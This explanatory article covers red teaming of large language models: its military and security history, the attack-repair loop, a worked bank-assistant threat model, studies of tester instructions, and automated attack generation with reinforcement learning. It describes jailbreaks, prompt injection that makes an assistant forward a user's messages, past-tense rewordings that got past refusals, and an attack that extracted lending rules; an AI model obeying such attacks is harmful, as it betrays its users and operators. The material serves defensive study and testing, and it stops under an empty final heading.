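# Red teaming as a defence for large language models: how it works, what it costs and how little is measured

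## What red teaming is and why it is counted as a defence

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures that the owner can then repair. Armies, airports and computer security departments use it, and since about 2022 developers of large language models have used it too. For them it mostly means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, defines it more broadly as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse.

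*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models*, a September 2024 survey by Cui, Xu and colleagues, lists red teaming among the defences of a language model, alongside filters and safety training. Red teaming is a friendly attack on the model, which does not by itself stop other attackers. It counts as a defence because of what the model's owner does afterwards.

### Language models and how they fail

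A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. By doing this repeatedly, it can hold a conversation or write code. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pre-training, the model learns the general patterns of language from an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions from examples of prompts (the inputs that a user gives it) paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer.

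Developers also use the later stages of training to teach refusal. They include examples in which the model politely refuses a dangerous request, and they reward similar answers. The model learns a strong habit of refusing requests that resemble those examples, but no line of code forbids it to explain, for instance, how to make a poison, so a request that looks different may get through. Cui and colleagues trace this weakness to the data. Pre-training draws on vast and varied text from the internet, while safety training depends on carefully curated examples, which cannot anticipate every hostile input. They cite researchers who got past the refusals of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with rewordings as simple as putting a harmful request in the past tense.

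A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Those safeguards include safety training and filters that screen inputs or outputs. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that jailbreaks are ordinary sentences, so anyone who can open a chatbot can try one.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a page that contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, and the assistant forwards them. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the person typing is usually the attacker, that person is usually the victim.

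### From war games to prompts

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Most accounts begin later, with American exercises in the Cold War. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, describe three that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US Air Force. One, played over two afternoons, simulated a crisis in Northern Europe. A BLUE team played the United States and Norway, a RED team played the Soviet Union, and a CONTROL team played every other country and ruled on what happened next. BLUE and RED spent about an hour in separate rooms drawing up contingency plans, then revealed them to each other in a seminar. Averch and Lavin wrote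 that the games could not predict a crisis but were useful for finding questions that deserved proper study.

Computer security had taken up the idea by the early 1970s in the form of "tiger teams", groups of experts who test a system's controls by attacking them. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) reported that they had broken into Multics, an operating system on which the Air Force hoped to handle Secret and Top Secret material side by side. They concluded that nobody could certify the system as secure. They also warned against relying on tiger teams, which can show that vulnerabilities exist but can never prove that none do. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up "red teams" in the 1980s to assess classified systems.

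The military meanwhile broadened its use of the term. After intelligence failures before the September 2001 attacks and during the Iraq war, the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue the opposing case. A red team in this broader sense does not have to play the enemy. The US Army War College's *Maximize Your Returns* argues for trained red-team members down to battalion level, mainly to improve the Army's own plans.

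Red teaming changed again when it was applied to language models. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight models. The challenges included getting a model to assert a wrong answer to a mathematics problem and getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET noted at the time that this involved little hacking in the older sense, and thought it closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into it. A computer red team tries to gain access it does not have, whereas the DEF CON participants already had all the access they needed and were trying to get a bad answer.

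Official definitions have shifted in the same way. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team* as people authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with the system's developers, and doesn't mention an adversary. The lexicon on AI.mil, a US defence site, simply calls AI red teaming an "evolving term".

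### The four-step loop

Cui and colleagues describe red teaming as a procedure with four steps:

1. **Simulate an attack scenario.** The researchers choose a realistic failure to aim for, such as abusive language or a leak of private information.
2. **Generate test cases.** A test case is one input, or one scripted conversation, for probing the target model (the model or product under test). People can write test cases, and so can another language model.
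3. **Detect susceptibility.** The team establishes whether the target model gives way to the attacks.
4. **Improve the model.** The developer uses the findings to change policies, procedures and technical defences.

The steps overlap in the survey's wording. Its description of test-case generation already mentions a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, which checks whether a test case could lead to harmful output. That is detection, which the survey then lists as a separate step. The two overlap probably because the survey also describes an automated method, published by Perez and colleagues in 2022, in which a language model produces the test cases and a classifier looks for harmful results in the same run. Keeping the two steps separate is clearer because they fail in different ways. Someone who writes poor test cases will miss flaws, while a poor judge, whether a person,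 a classifier or a language model, will miscount the flaws that the test cases expose.

The number researchers quote most is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the judge counts as successful. If a team makes 200 attacks and 14 succeed, the rate is 7%. But if those attacks were five tries at each of 40 forbidden requests, and the 14 successes were spread over ten of the requests, the rate counted by goal is 25%. The rate also depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Developers and reviewers use such rates to follow progress. For example, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that success rates for prompt injection fell over time as training methods improved.

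In practice, red teaming takes more than one round. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says OpenAI began with a hypothesis about where the risks were highest, tested those areas, adjusted, and held further rounds as it added new mitigations. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and industry professionals from fields as different as chemistry and education.

### Why the repair makes it a defence

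If a red team finds a phrasing that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot and the developer does nothing about it, the phrasing will still work for users. In a post on the limits of red teaming, CSET (2025) writes that "red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". CSET adds that people tend to hear a promise to red-team a model for safety as a promise that the model will be safe.

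*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. The flaw was known in both cases, but that knowledge protected people only where a developer had acted on it.

In their survey, Cui and colleagues class red teaming with content filtering as an "exogenous" defence, one that sets rules and constraints on a model's inputs or outputs. This seems a slightly odd fit, because red teaming doesn't block anything itself, as a filter does. It shows which defences need work, and any protection comes from the fourth step, the repair. That repair may well be retraining, which the survey classes as an "endogenous" defence because it changes the model itself. Cui and colleagues include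 the repair in their definition of red teaming, so they can fairly call the whole process a defence, provided the repair is carried out.

Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems the team found, ranks them by risk, fixes them, and checks that the fixes have not introduced new ones.

Flaws in AI systems are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues note that a small code change often removes a conventional security flaw, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and a decade of research has made little progress on the problem. A system's owner can still add layers around the model, such as filters and monitoring, to make attacks harder, but these repairs need testing to show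 how well they hold up.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and bug bounties

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare different models or versions of the same model. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to running existing tests on a program, and red teaming to discovering new bugs and writing new tests for them. A model can therefore do very well on a safety benchmark and still fail when someone tries something the benchmark's compilers never thought of. A red team's findings can later go into a benchmark, but by then the developer knows about them too.

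Red teaming is closely related to penetration testing. Most of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry describe assessors trying to get around a system's security features, often under specific constraints. A penetration tester looks for ways into a system, while a cyber red team imitates an adversary and may target employees or buildings if that adversary would. The red team often gives the defenders no warning, since part of the aim is to see whether they notice. Many language-model exercises have no defenders on duty, and in that respect they are more like penetration tests.

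In a bug bounty, a system's owner makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report, but does not choose who takes part or direct their work. A client pays a red team to look for flaws, whether or not it finds any, and can tell it where to look. That makes it easier to say afterwards what the team tried.

### A dispute over the name

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and should be practised as one. Their main reason is that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. A chatbot with a well-trained model is still insecure if its connection to the company's database is, and a team that only types prompts will miss that flaw. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice in things that AI teams tend to skip, such as describing a realistic attacker and agreeing on rules of engagement.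 Their evidence is a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory stages that appear in the cyber literature.

Sinha and colleagues also report the opposing view, whose proponents think AI systems differ in kind from other software and want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties. They fear that treating AI red teaming as a form of cybersecurity will impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do, because an adversary follows the path of least resistance through both. This is a good answer where there is an adversary, but it is weaker for failures that need none, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a distressed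 user who asked in good faith. Sinha and colleagues do count such harms among the risks of AI and recommend bringing in psychologists, but they still call the emulation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming.

Majumdar and colleagues define red teaming more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole system, including its makers and users. They argue that the AI industry has narrowed it to a hunt for flaws in models. Their central question is what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure under real-world conditions. They would use red teaming at every stage from the first idea to retirement, and at the first stage they would include the question of whether the problem needs AI at all. They call this the original intent of red teaming, but the history they give only partly supports that claim. The Prussians' red pieces of 1812 stood for an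 enemy, as did RAND's RED team, and the school for contrarian thinking came almost two centuries after the Prussians. The RAND games do support the claim somewhat, since Averch and Lavin valued them for the thinking they provoked.

The two papers agree that testing a model by itself is too narrow, but they disagree about whether red teaming needs an attacker. Practitioners disagree too. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that do red teaming under contract described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while a risk management expert described advance testing to keep harmful content out of a model's answers. The broad definition covers more of what can go wrong, but it makes red teaming much harder to measure, because a review of a product's business case and a thousand automated jailbreak attempts would both qualify, and no single success rate could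 cover both.

### Cost and missing statistics

Cui and colleagues note that red teaming can use a lot of resources and needs skilled people who can imitate a sophisticated attacker. They also point to a lack of comprehensive statistics on its effectiveness and outcomes, which they attribute to the methods being new.

The survey offers little support for either complaint. It cites three papers on cost, all from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and nothing on the missing statistics. The field's youth can hardly be the only reason for their absence, since Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that when testers broke into a system, its managers kept the details from the public. How much skilled labour and computing it takes to run the loop properly, and how much safer a model is afterwards, both need better answers than the survey gives.

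## Simulating an attack: choosing the threat, the testers and the instructions

The first step in Cui and colleagues' loop, simulating an attack scenario, is mostly planning. Before testing begins, the organisers decide which failures to look for, whose attack to imitate, how much access to give the testers, whom to recruit and when to stop. They then write instructions based on these decisions for the testers, who may be people or other language models.

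Most of these decisions are part of a threat model, a description of who the attackers are, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Suppose a bank is about to add a customer-service assistant to its website. The assistant runs on a commercial language model, which the bank accesses through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The assistant answers questions about fees, loans and disputed payments using the bank's help pages and internal policy documents, and it can read a logged-in customer's account.

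### The harms in scope

Verma and colleagues want organisers to define the harms before the red teaming starts, and suggest the usage policies of the large AI developers as a first draft. A bank will need to add to them. For finance, Verma and colleagues give the example of abstaining from investment advice. Such advice hardly belongs on a general list of dangerous outputs, since human advisers give it routinely.

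Some harms are easy to agree on, such as a leak of a customer's data, but others depend on the bank's judgement. For example, the bank has to decide whether the assistant may tell a customer which of two savings accounts would suit her better. If it doesn't, one tester may report an answer that another would ignore. The bank should also list harms that involve no attacker, such as the assistant inventing a deadline when a customer asks how long she has to dispute a payment.

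Leal (2026), in *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable*, notes that since 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has held chatbots to the same consumer-protection standards as human agents. Leal set up 24 models as banking assistants and ran automated attacks on them. The attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 1% to over 64%. One prompt, written as a researcher's enquiry, drew out rules for scoring a borrower's creditworthiness, including the exact weight of payment history. Some replies began with a refusal but then disclosed the information.

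Leal works for TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company that sells red-teaming tools, so he has an interest in alarming results. He also doesn't say whether the model had access to real scoring rules or made up plausible ones. A fraud ring could use real rules to tailor its loan applications, but invented ones would mislead it. If a bank lists its secrets beforehand, testers can check what they extract against the list.

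According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a TELUS Digital benchmark of banking assistants covered privacy breaches, fraud, cyber threats, self-harm, discrimination and terrorism. A team that divided its time evenly among these would have little left for fraud. In its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute advises organisers to concentrate on the actual risks of the field in which the system works, because people can phrase requests in so many ways that exhaustive testing is hard. The institute recommends asking experts in that field, who at a bank might be a fraud investigator and a complaints handler.

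### The attacker and the access

Verma and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require. Anyone can attack through the chat window. Someone with API access can also adjust the model's settings, one of which can expose the probabilities the model assigns to individual words. Other attacks go through the documents and web pages the model reads. Attacks on the training data or on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, need access that usually only insiders or states have.

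The bank's fraud ring would use the chat window, perhaps from many accounts. An attacker using prompt injection would need a way to put text into something the assistant reads. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the American bank Capital One, includes poisoned knowledge sources of this kind among the attacks on the infrastructure around a model. If only bank staff can edit the help pages, outsiders will find it hard to poison them. But if the bank later lets customers upload letters for the assistant to summarise, every customer will be able to put text into something it reads, and the old threat model will be out of date.

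Organisers also decide how much the testers know about the system. In black-box testing they know nothing about its inner workings, in white-box testing they know them well, and grey-box testing is in between. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers black-box testing closest to an attacker's position, while white-box testing lets the team target particular defences. The bank's choice is limited because it rents its model and can't show anyone the inside of it, but it can show testers the parts it built, including its filters and the standing instructions it gives the model.

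Another choice is whether to attack the live system or a copy. Attacks on the live system can slow the service for real customers and interfere with its alarms, but a copy may behave differently. The institute also wants the team to agree in advance when to halt and whom to call, in case it finds something urgent or a real attack begins during the exercise.

### The testers and the limit

The Japan AI Safety Institute asks for attackers who know both AI and conventional security and who are independent of the system's managers. It also asks for specialists in the system's field to help plan the attacks and prepare the final report. The bank needs both kinds of people, because a skilled jailbreaker may extract an answer about disputed payments without noticing that the deadline in it is wrong, while a consumer-credit lawyer would notice the error but might not be able to get the assistant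 to make it.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found exercises that gave human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks. Automated methods tend to limit the number of queries instead. PAIR, for example, stops after 20. These limits belong in the threat model because they represent how long an attacker would keep trying. If the bank's assistant withstands 20 queries, the bank still doesn't know whether it would withstand an attacker who tries more.

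Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore recommends deciding in advance what counts as a success and how many times to repeat each attack.

The bank's threat model, together with its plan for the test, might look like this:

| Decision | The bank's choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Leaks of customer data or lending rules; wrong answers about fees and disputes | Hate speech, self-harm, investment advice |
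| People imitated | A fraud ring that wants to know which loan applications pass; a customer with an honest question | Dishonest staff, foreign states |
| Access | The chat window, with a test customer's login | The API, the document store, the weights |
| Testers' knowledge | The bank's standing instructions, filters and list of documents | How the developer trained the model |
| Environment | A copy of the system with fictitious accounts | Live traffic and live alarms |
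| Testers | Two security testers, a fraud investigator, a consumer-credit lawyer | People who write to the bank in other languages |
| Limit | Two weeks, with at most 50 messages in a conversation | An attacker who keeps trying for months |
| Success | A listed secret or a wrong rule in at least one of ten repeats | Failures too rare to show up in ten repeats |

The limit refers to conversations because the assistant keeps track of what a customer has already typed. Purpura and colleagues consider single-message attacks ideal for applications without memory, but of limited use against systems that rely on the conversation's history. Some attacks on those systems work only after several turns.

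### How the manuals arrange the work

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which a nonprofit foundation for software security published in October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what each phase contained in the July draft:

1. **Planning and scoping.** The team sets its objectives and rules of engagement and brings together the skills it needs.
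2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting.** Testers gather information about the target. For example, they infer from its refusals which family of models it belongs to.
3. **Surface mapping.** They chart every point at which someone could reach or influence the system, and turn the chart into a test plan.
4. **Exploitation.** They attack.
5. **Persistence and escalation.** They check whether a compromise outlasts the chat session, for instance in an agent's memory, and whether it opens the way to forbidden actions.
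6. **Post-exploitation and impact.** They work out what data the attack exposed and how severe the damage is.
7. **Evaluation and reporting.** They score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
8. **Post-engagement and remediation.** The organisation adds successful attacks to its routine tests and its monitoring.

The first three phases correspond roughly to the first step of Cui and colleagues' loop. The Japan AI Safety Institute devotes even more of its process to preparation. Seven of its 15 steps come before the first attack, including management approval and budgeting, which a manual for testers can more easily leave to others. The sequence in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* is shorter, but it also covers objectives, the system and its threats before any attack scenario.

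OWASP and the Japanese institute differ more in how testers learn about their target. The OWASP manual has testers probe the system for clues as part of reconnaissance, whereas the institute has them collect diagrams and a list of existing defences. A bank testing its own assistant can get this information with less effort by asking for it, but probing is still worth some time because it shows how much an outsider could find out.

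Neither the institute's steps nor Cui and colleagues' loop includes a persistence phase like OWASP's. This phase matters most for systems that have memory or act on a user's behalf. If the bank's assistant keeps nothing after a chat ends, a compromise has few ways to last beyond that chat.

### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Once the organisers have a threat model, somebody has to explain it to the testers. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the wording of the explanation changes what testers find. They compare this possible effect to the framing effect in psychology, in which people choose differently when the same problem is worded differently.

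They first reviewed 228 earlier cases (38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods) and found thirteen dimensions on which the instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the harm, how long it is, whether it gives worked examples, and whether it defines what counts as harmful. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the target and how to reach it, the conduct allowed, the tester's role, the evaluation method, the format of the findings, the limits on time or queries, whether testers work at the same time, and their incentives.

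Instructions vary widely in scope and length. The instruction in one exercise was simply to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories. Some instructions for automated attackers were one line long and others more than 500 words. Instructions for people often set limits. Under one set, security professionals were not allowed to carry out destructive actions but had to document that they were feasible. Instructions for attacking models, by contrast, commonly state that no ethical or legal constraints apply, perhaps because the model's safety training would otherwise make it refuse.

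### What 22,500 simulated attacks showed

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied the instructions but kept the attacker and its method the same. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three domains of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of precision, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the domain, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for directions for making a particular poison.

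From each set, the same model wrote 100 attacks and refined them with PAIR, a method in which an attacking model rewrites a prompt based on a judge's scores. The researchers ran them all against five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced a usable response. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

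| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Precision | 18.3% for a domain, 16.1% for a subdomain, 17.3% for a specific harm |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the one for definitions only narrowly. The evidence for them is uneven because the researchers assigned the domain and precision themselves but took length, examples and definitions as they found them in the rewritten texts. Only the templates from Anthropic and the UK institute contained examples, and only those from Meta and the UK institute contained definitions. The seven-point gap for examples therefore comes from comparing two templates with three others that differ in many more ways, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge.

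They also repeated the experiment using an unnamed frontier model, one of the most capable available, to write the instructions and the attacks, and success rates rose. But the effects of examples and definitions were not statistically significant in the main test until the researchers dropped the term that allowed for other differences between templates. Dropping it added no evidence, since there were still only five templates.

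Medium-length instructions did worst, and Feffer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Short instructions may leave the attacking model free to use its existing knowledge, and long ones may give it material to work with, while medium ones restrict it without providing enough material. After statistical adjustment, medium instructions still did worst, but short ones did better than long ones, the reverse of their order in the table. When the frontier model was the target, length made no detectable difference.

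The effect of more specific instructions depended on the harm. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For the other two domains, success fell as the instructions became narrower. Against GLM-5.2, the largest open-weight target, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, and about 5% when they named loss of life or the poison. The broad instructions may have exposed gaps that the narrow ones missed, or they may have led to milder requests, which models refuse less often. The success rate counts mild and grave harms equally, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better red team.

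Feffer and colleagues compared the effect of the instructions with that of the choice of model using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical change of harm domain (one standard deviation in their statistical model) shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Upward shifts of these sizes would raise a success rate of 17% to roughly 20% and 21% respectively. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

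That holds for these five targets, but not when the frontier model is included. It was so much harder to attack that, with it included, a typical change of target shifts the odds by a factor of about 5.7, by the same calculation from the reported variance. So the choice of harm matters about as much as the choice of model only among models that are about equally easy to attack.

No human testers took part, although all five templates came from exercises written for people. This matters most for definitions of harm, which Feffer and colleagues suggest may trigger a model's safety refusal. If so, the result may not carry over to human testers, who might well do better with a clear definition. All the scores also come from a single judge, and another could have produced different rates.

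### Harms that nobody asked about

What a red-teaming exercise finds depends partly on the instructions its organisers write. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

If the bank's testers made 500 attempts to extract lending rules and all of them failed, the success rate would be 0%. Investment advice would have no success rate, because the bank left it out of the test. Someone who read only "no successful attacks" in a summary could not tell that investment advice was never tested.

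A tester might still come across an unlisted harm, but the scoring can miss it. The judge in the experiment rated each answer against the attack's task, and gave its lowest score to refusals and to answers irrelevant to that task. If a tester asks for the lending rules and the assistant refuses but adds a tip about which shares to buy, the attack would count as a failure.

The bank also can't safely infer how well a model resists one kind of harmful request from how well it resists another. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, one of the five open-weight targets, 9.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions specifically requested a long passage from a copyrighted novel, and 33.2% succeeded when they specifically requested help with self-harm.

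Feffer and colleagues want red teams to publish their instructions along with their success rates. If the text of the instructions could help attackers, teams would describe the instructions on the thirteen dimensions instead of publishing them. The bank would do this by including the right-hand column of its table in the report.

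## Producing test cases by hand and by program

The second step of the loop turns the threat model and the instructions into test cases. For the bank's customer-service assistant, these might be a few hundred questions and scripted conversations designed to extract customer data or lending rules. People can write them by hand. Since 2022 researchers have also used language models to write them, and by 2026 some were using models to design the attack methods too.

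### Datasets that people write

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had built or reused datasets of test cases. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so their practices may differ from those at large developers.

Ten of the 22 started from an existing dataset. This makes results easy to compare with earlier papers, but the new dataset keeps the old one's definition of harm. Anyone who samples from BeaverTails, a public collection of malicious questions, also gets its 14 categories. The new dataset also keeps the old one's repetition, so a team that runs 500 prompts can end up with far fewer than 500 separate tests. One interviewee noted that BeaverTails has more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries reword the same one. Another found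 that many prompts in AdvBench, a popular benchmark, differed only superficially.

Building a dataset from scratch gives its makers more control, but they still have to decide what belongs in it. One team testing models on social stigmas collected them by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

Four interviewees collected real attempts to break a model, for example from competitions or an online forum, and then had to sort them. One had fixed 22 risk categories in advance, which could miss unexpected harms. Another grouped the attempts afterwards into six types. This can accommodate unexpected harms, but someone else might have grouped the attempts differently.

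The interviewees disagreed about whether a dataset can be representative. One thought his was representative because it contained examples from every category of a published taxonomy of risks. Another, who ran jailbreaking competitions, said no dataset could be, because people keep inventing new attacks. The second argument is stronger, since a taxonomy can list only the harms its authors thought of.

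Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, although some said that conversations expose more. One described a request that a model refuses when a user asks directly but grants after several turns that hide the user's intention. The bank allowed its testers 50 messages per conversation, and a dataset of single messages would leave most of such a conversation untested.

Twenty interviewees thought of red teaming as a search through all possible prompts. No group of people can try more than a small fraction of them, which is the usual argument for automating the search.

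### Four ways to have a model write the questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model attack another with questions, while a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was offensive. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was Gopher with different instructions. They tried four ways of producing the questions, three of which built on the results of an earlier one.

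In *zero-shot generation*, the attacker receives no examples. The researchers gave it a one-line heading for a list of questions to ask someone, and let it continue the list until it had produced half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%), and nobody had to write a question by hand. The researchers could test for a different flaw by changing the heading. When they changed it to request questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some of the numbers belonged to real people or hospitals.

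Zero-shot generation is an unguided search that tends to produce questions on topics common in the attacker model's training data. Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly so that rarer topics would appear at all.

*Few-shot generation* gives the attacker five of the zero-shot questions to imitate before it continues the list. The program draws them at random, weighting each by e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply to the question was offensive and T was set to 0.1. A question with an r of 0.9 is therefore e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be drawn as one with an r of 0.1. The method produced more offensive replies than zero-shot generation, with similar variety. Its weakness is that it imitates failures the zero-shot search already found.

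In *supervised learning*, the researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had worked, making only one pass through the data to preserve some variety. The attacker then drew offensive replies about as often as few-shot generation did, but with less varied questions. It served mainly as the starting point for the last method.

In *reinforcement learning*, the attacking model writes a question, receives a reward based on how offensive the reply is, and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot replied offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so training rewarded the attacker for repeating that question. A more cautious setting produced questions about as varied and effective as a set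 written by paid people.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

The setting that made the difference was the strength of a penalty. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective in a form that simplifies to this:

maximise: average of R(y) − β × D(π, π₀)

Here y is the target's reply and R(y) is the judge's harm score for it. The attacker is π, and π₀ is the original model it was trained from. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every prompt the same probability and grows as the attacker drifts from the original. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Researchers include the penalty because an attacker trained only to raise the harm score may end up writing gibberish that happens to work.

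Suppose the bank trains an attacker to extract its lending rules, and the attacker has only four approaches, all equally likely at first. The attacker that maximises the objective uses each approach in proportion to its original probability multiplied by e^(R/β). With invented harm scores, that gives:

| Approach | Harm score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
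| Poses as a researcher | 0.9 | 25% | 31.5% | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Poses as a bank employee | 0.8 | 25% | 28.5% | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| Asks for a sample application | 0.7 | 25% | 25.8% | 9.0% | under 0.1% |
| Asks outright | 0.1 | 25% | 14.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| **Average harm score** | | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

As the penalty weakens, the average harm score rises to 0.90, and two approaches that work nearly as well as the best one almost disappear from the test. If the bank then blocks people who pose as researchers, its assistant will still give in to people who pose as employees, and the bank will have had very little warning of this from the test.

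Researchers call this *mode collapse*. It can be worse in actual training than the formula suggests. The formula would keep two approaches with the same harm score, but Hong and colleagues argue that training reinforces whichever effective prompts it finds first. The objective doesn't reward the attacker for trying something new.

A larger β preserves variety but keeps the attacker close to the original model, which may not be very good at attacking. In the table, an attacker with a β of 1 still asks outright in 14% of its attempts.

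### Diversity and coverage

Diversity is how much the test cases differ from one another. Perez and colleagues measured it with Self-BLEU, which compares each prompt with others in the same set and scores how many short runs of words they share. Scores range from 0 for little overlap to 1 for near-copies, so a lower score means a more diverse set. But Self-BLEU measures only wording, so two prompts that use the same trick in different words will count as diverse.

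Another measure uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A program converts each prompt into an embedding and averages the distances between them. This detects paraphrases, but it can still overstate the variety of prompts that apply one trick to many subjects.

Coverage is the share of possible kinds of attack that the test cases include, so measuring it requires a list of those kinds. The bank might list four harms and five styles of attack, which gives 20 combinations. Suppose its attacker makes 200 attempts, all posing as a researcher to extract lending rules, and 180 succeed. The success rate is 90%, but the attempts cover only one of the 20 combinations. Trying the other 19 would lower the attacker's success rate unless those attempts succeeded at least 90% of the time.

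High diversity doesn't guarantee coverage either. Hong and colleagues point out that a handful of prompts can be very different from one another and still leave most of the effective ones undiscovered. Nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws, so coverage can only be measured against an incomplete one.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of reward to the objective. An *entropy bonus* rewards the attacker for spreading its probabilities over many prompts. It earns *novelty rewards* when a prompt differs, in wording or in meaning, from everything it has written so far in training. These shrink each time it repeats a prompt, so it has to try different ones to keep earning them.

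They tested this with a small attacker, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the new attacker drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning did, with much more varied prompts. Against models that follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies. An alternative method that rewarded variety in the target's replies increased the variety of the prompts much less, because a repeated prompt can still produce a new reply.

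*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a two-step method for generating attacks. First, a language model lists many goals, each with a yes-or-no test of success. For prompt injection, one goal was to make an assistant urge its user to exercise daily. Then reinforcement learning trains an attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given. Because the goals vary, the attacker is less likely to keep producing attacks on a single subject.

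This worked well by the usual measures. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker often relied on a small set of tactics. So they had it write several attacks in a row, with its earlier ones in view, and rewarded it for attacks that succeeded and differed in style from the previous ones. They had to design a new measure of diversity for this, one that focuses on style. Their experience is a good reason to read a sample of the prompts, whatever the diversity score.

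### Searches that fill a grid

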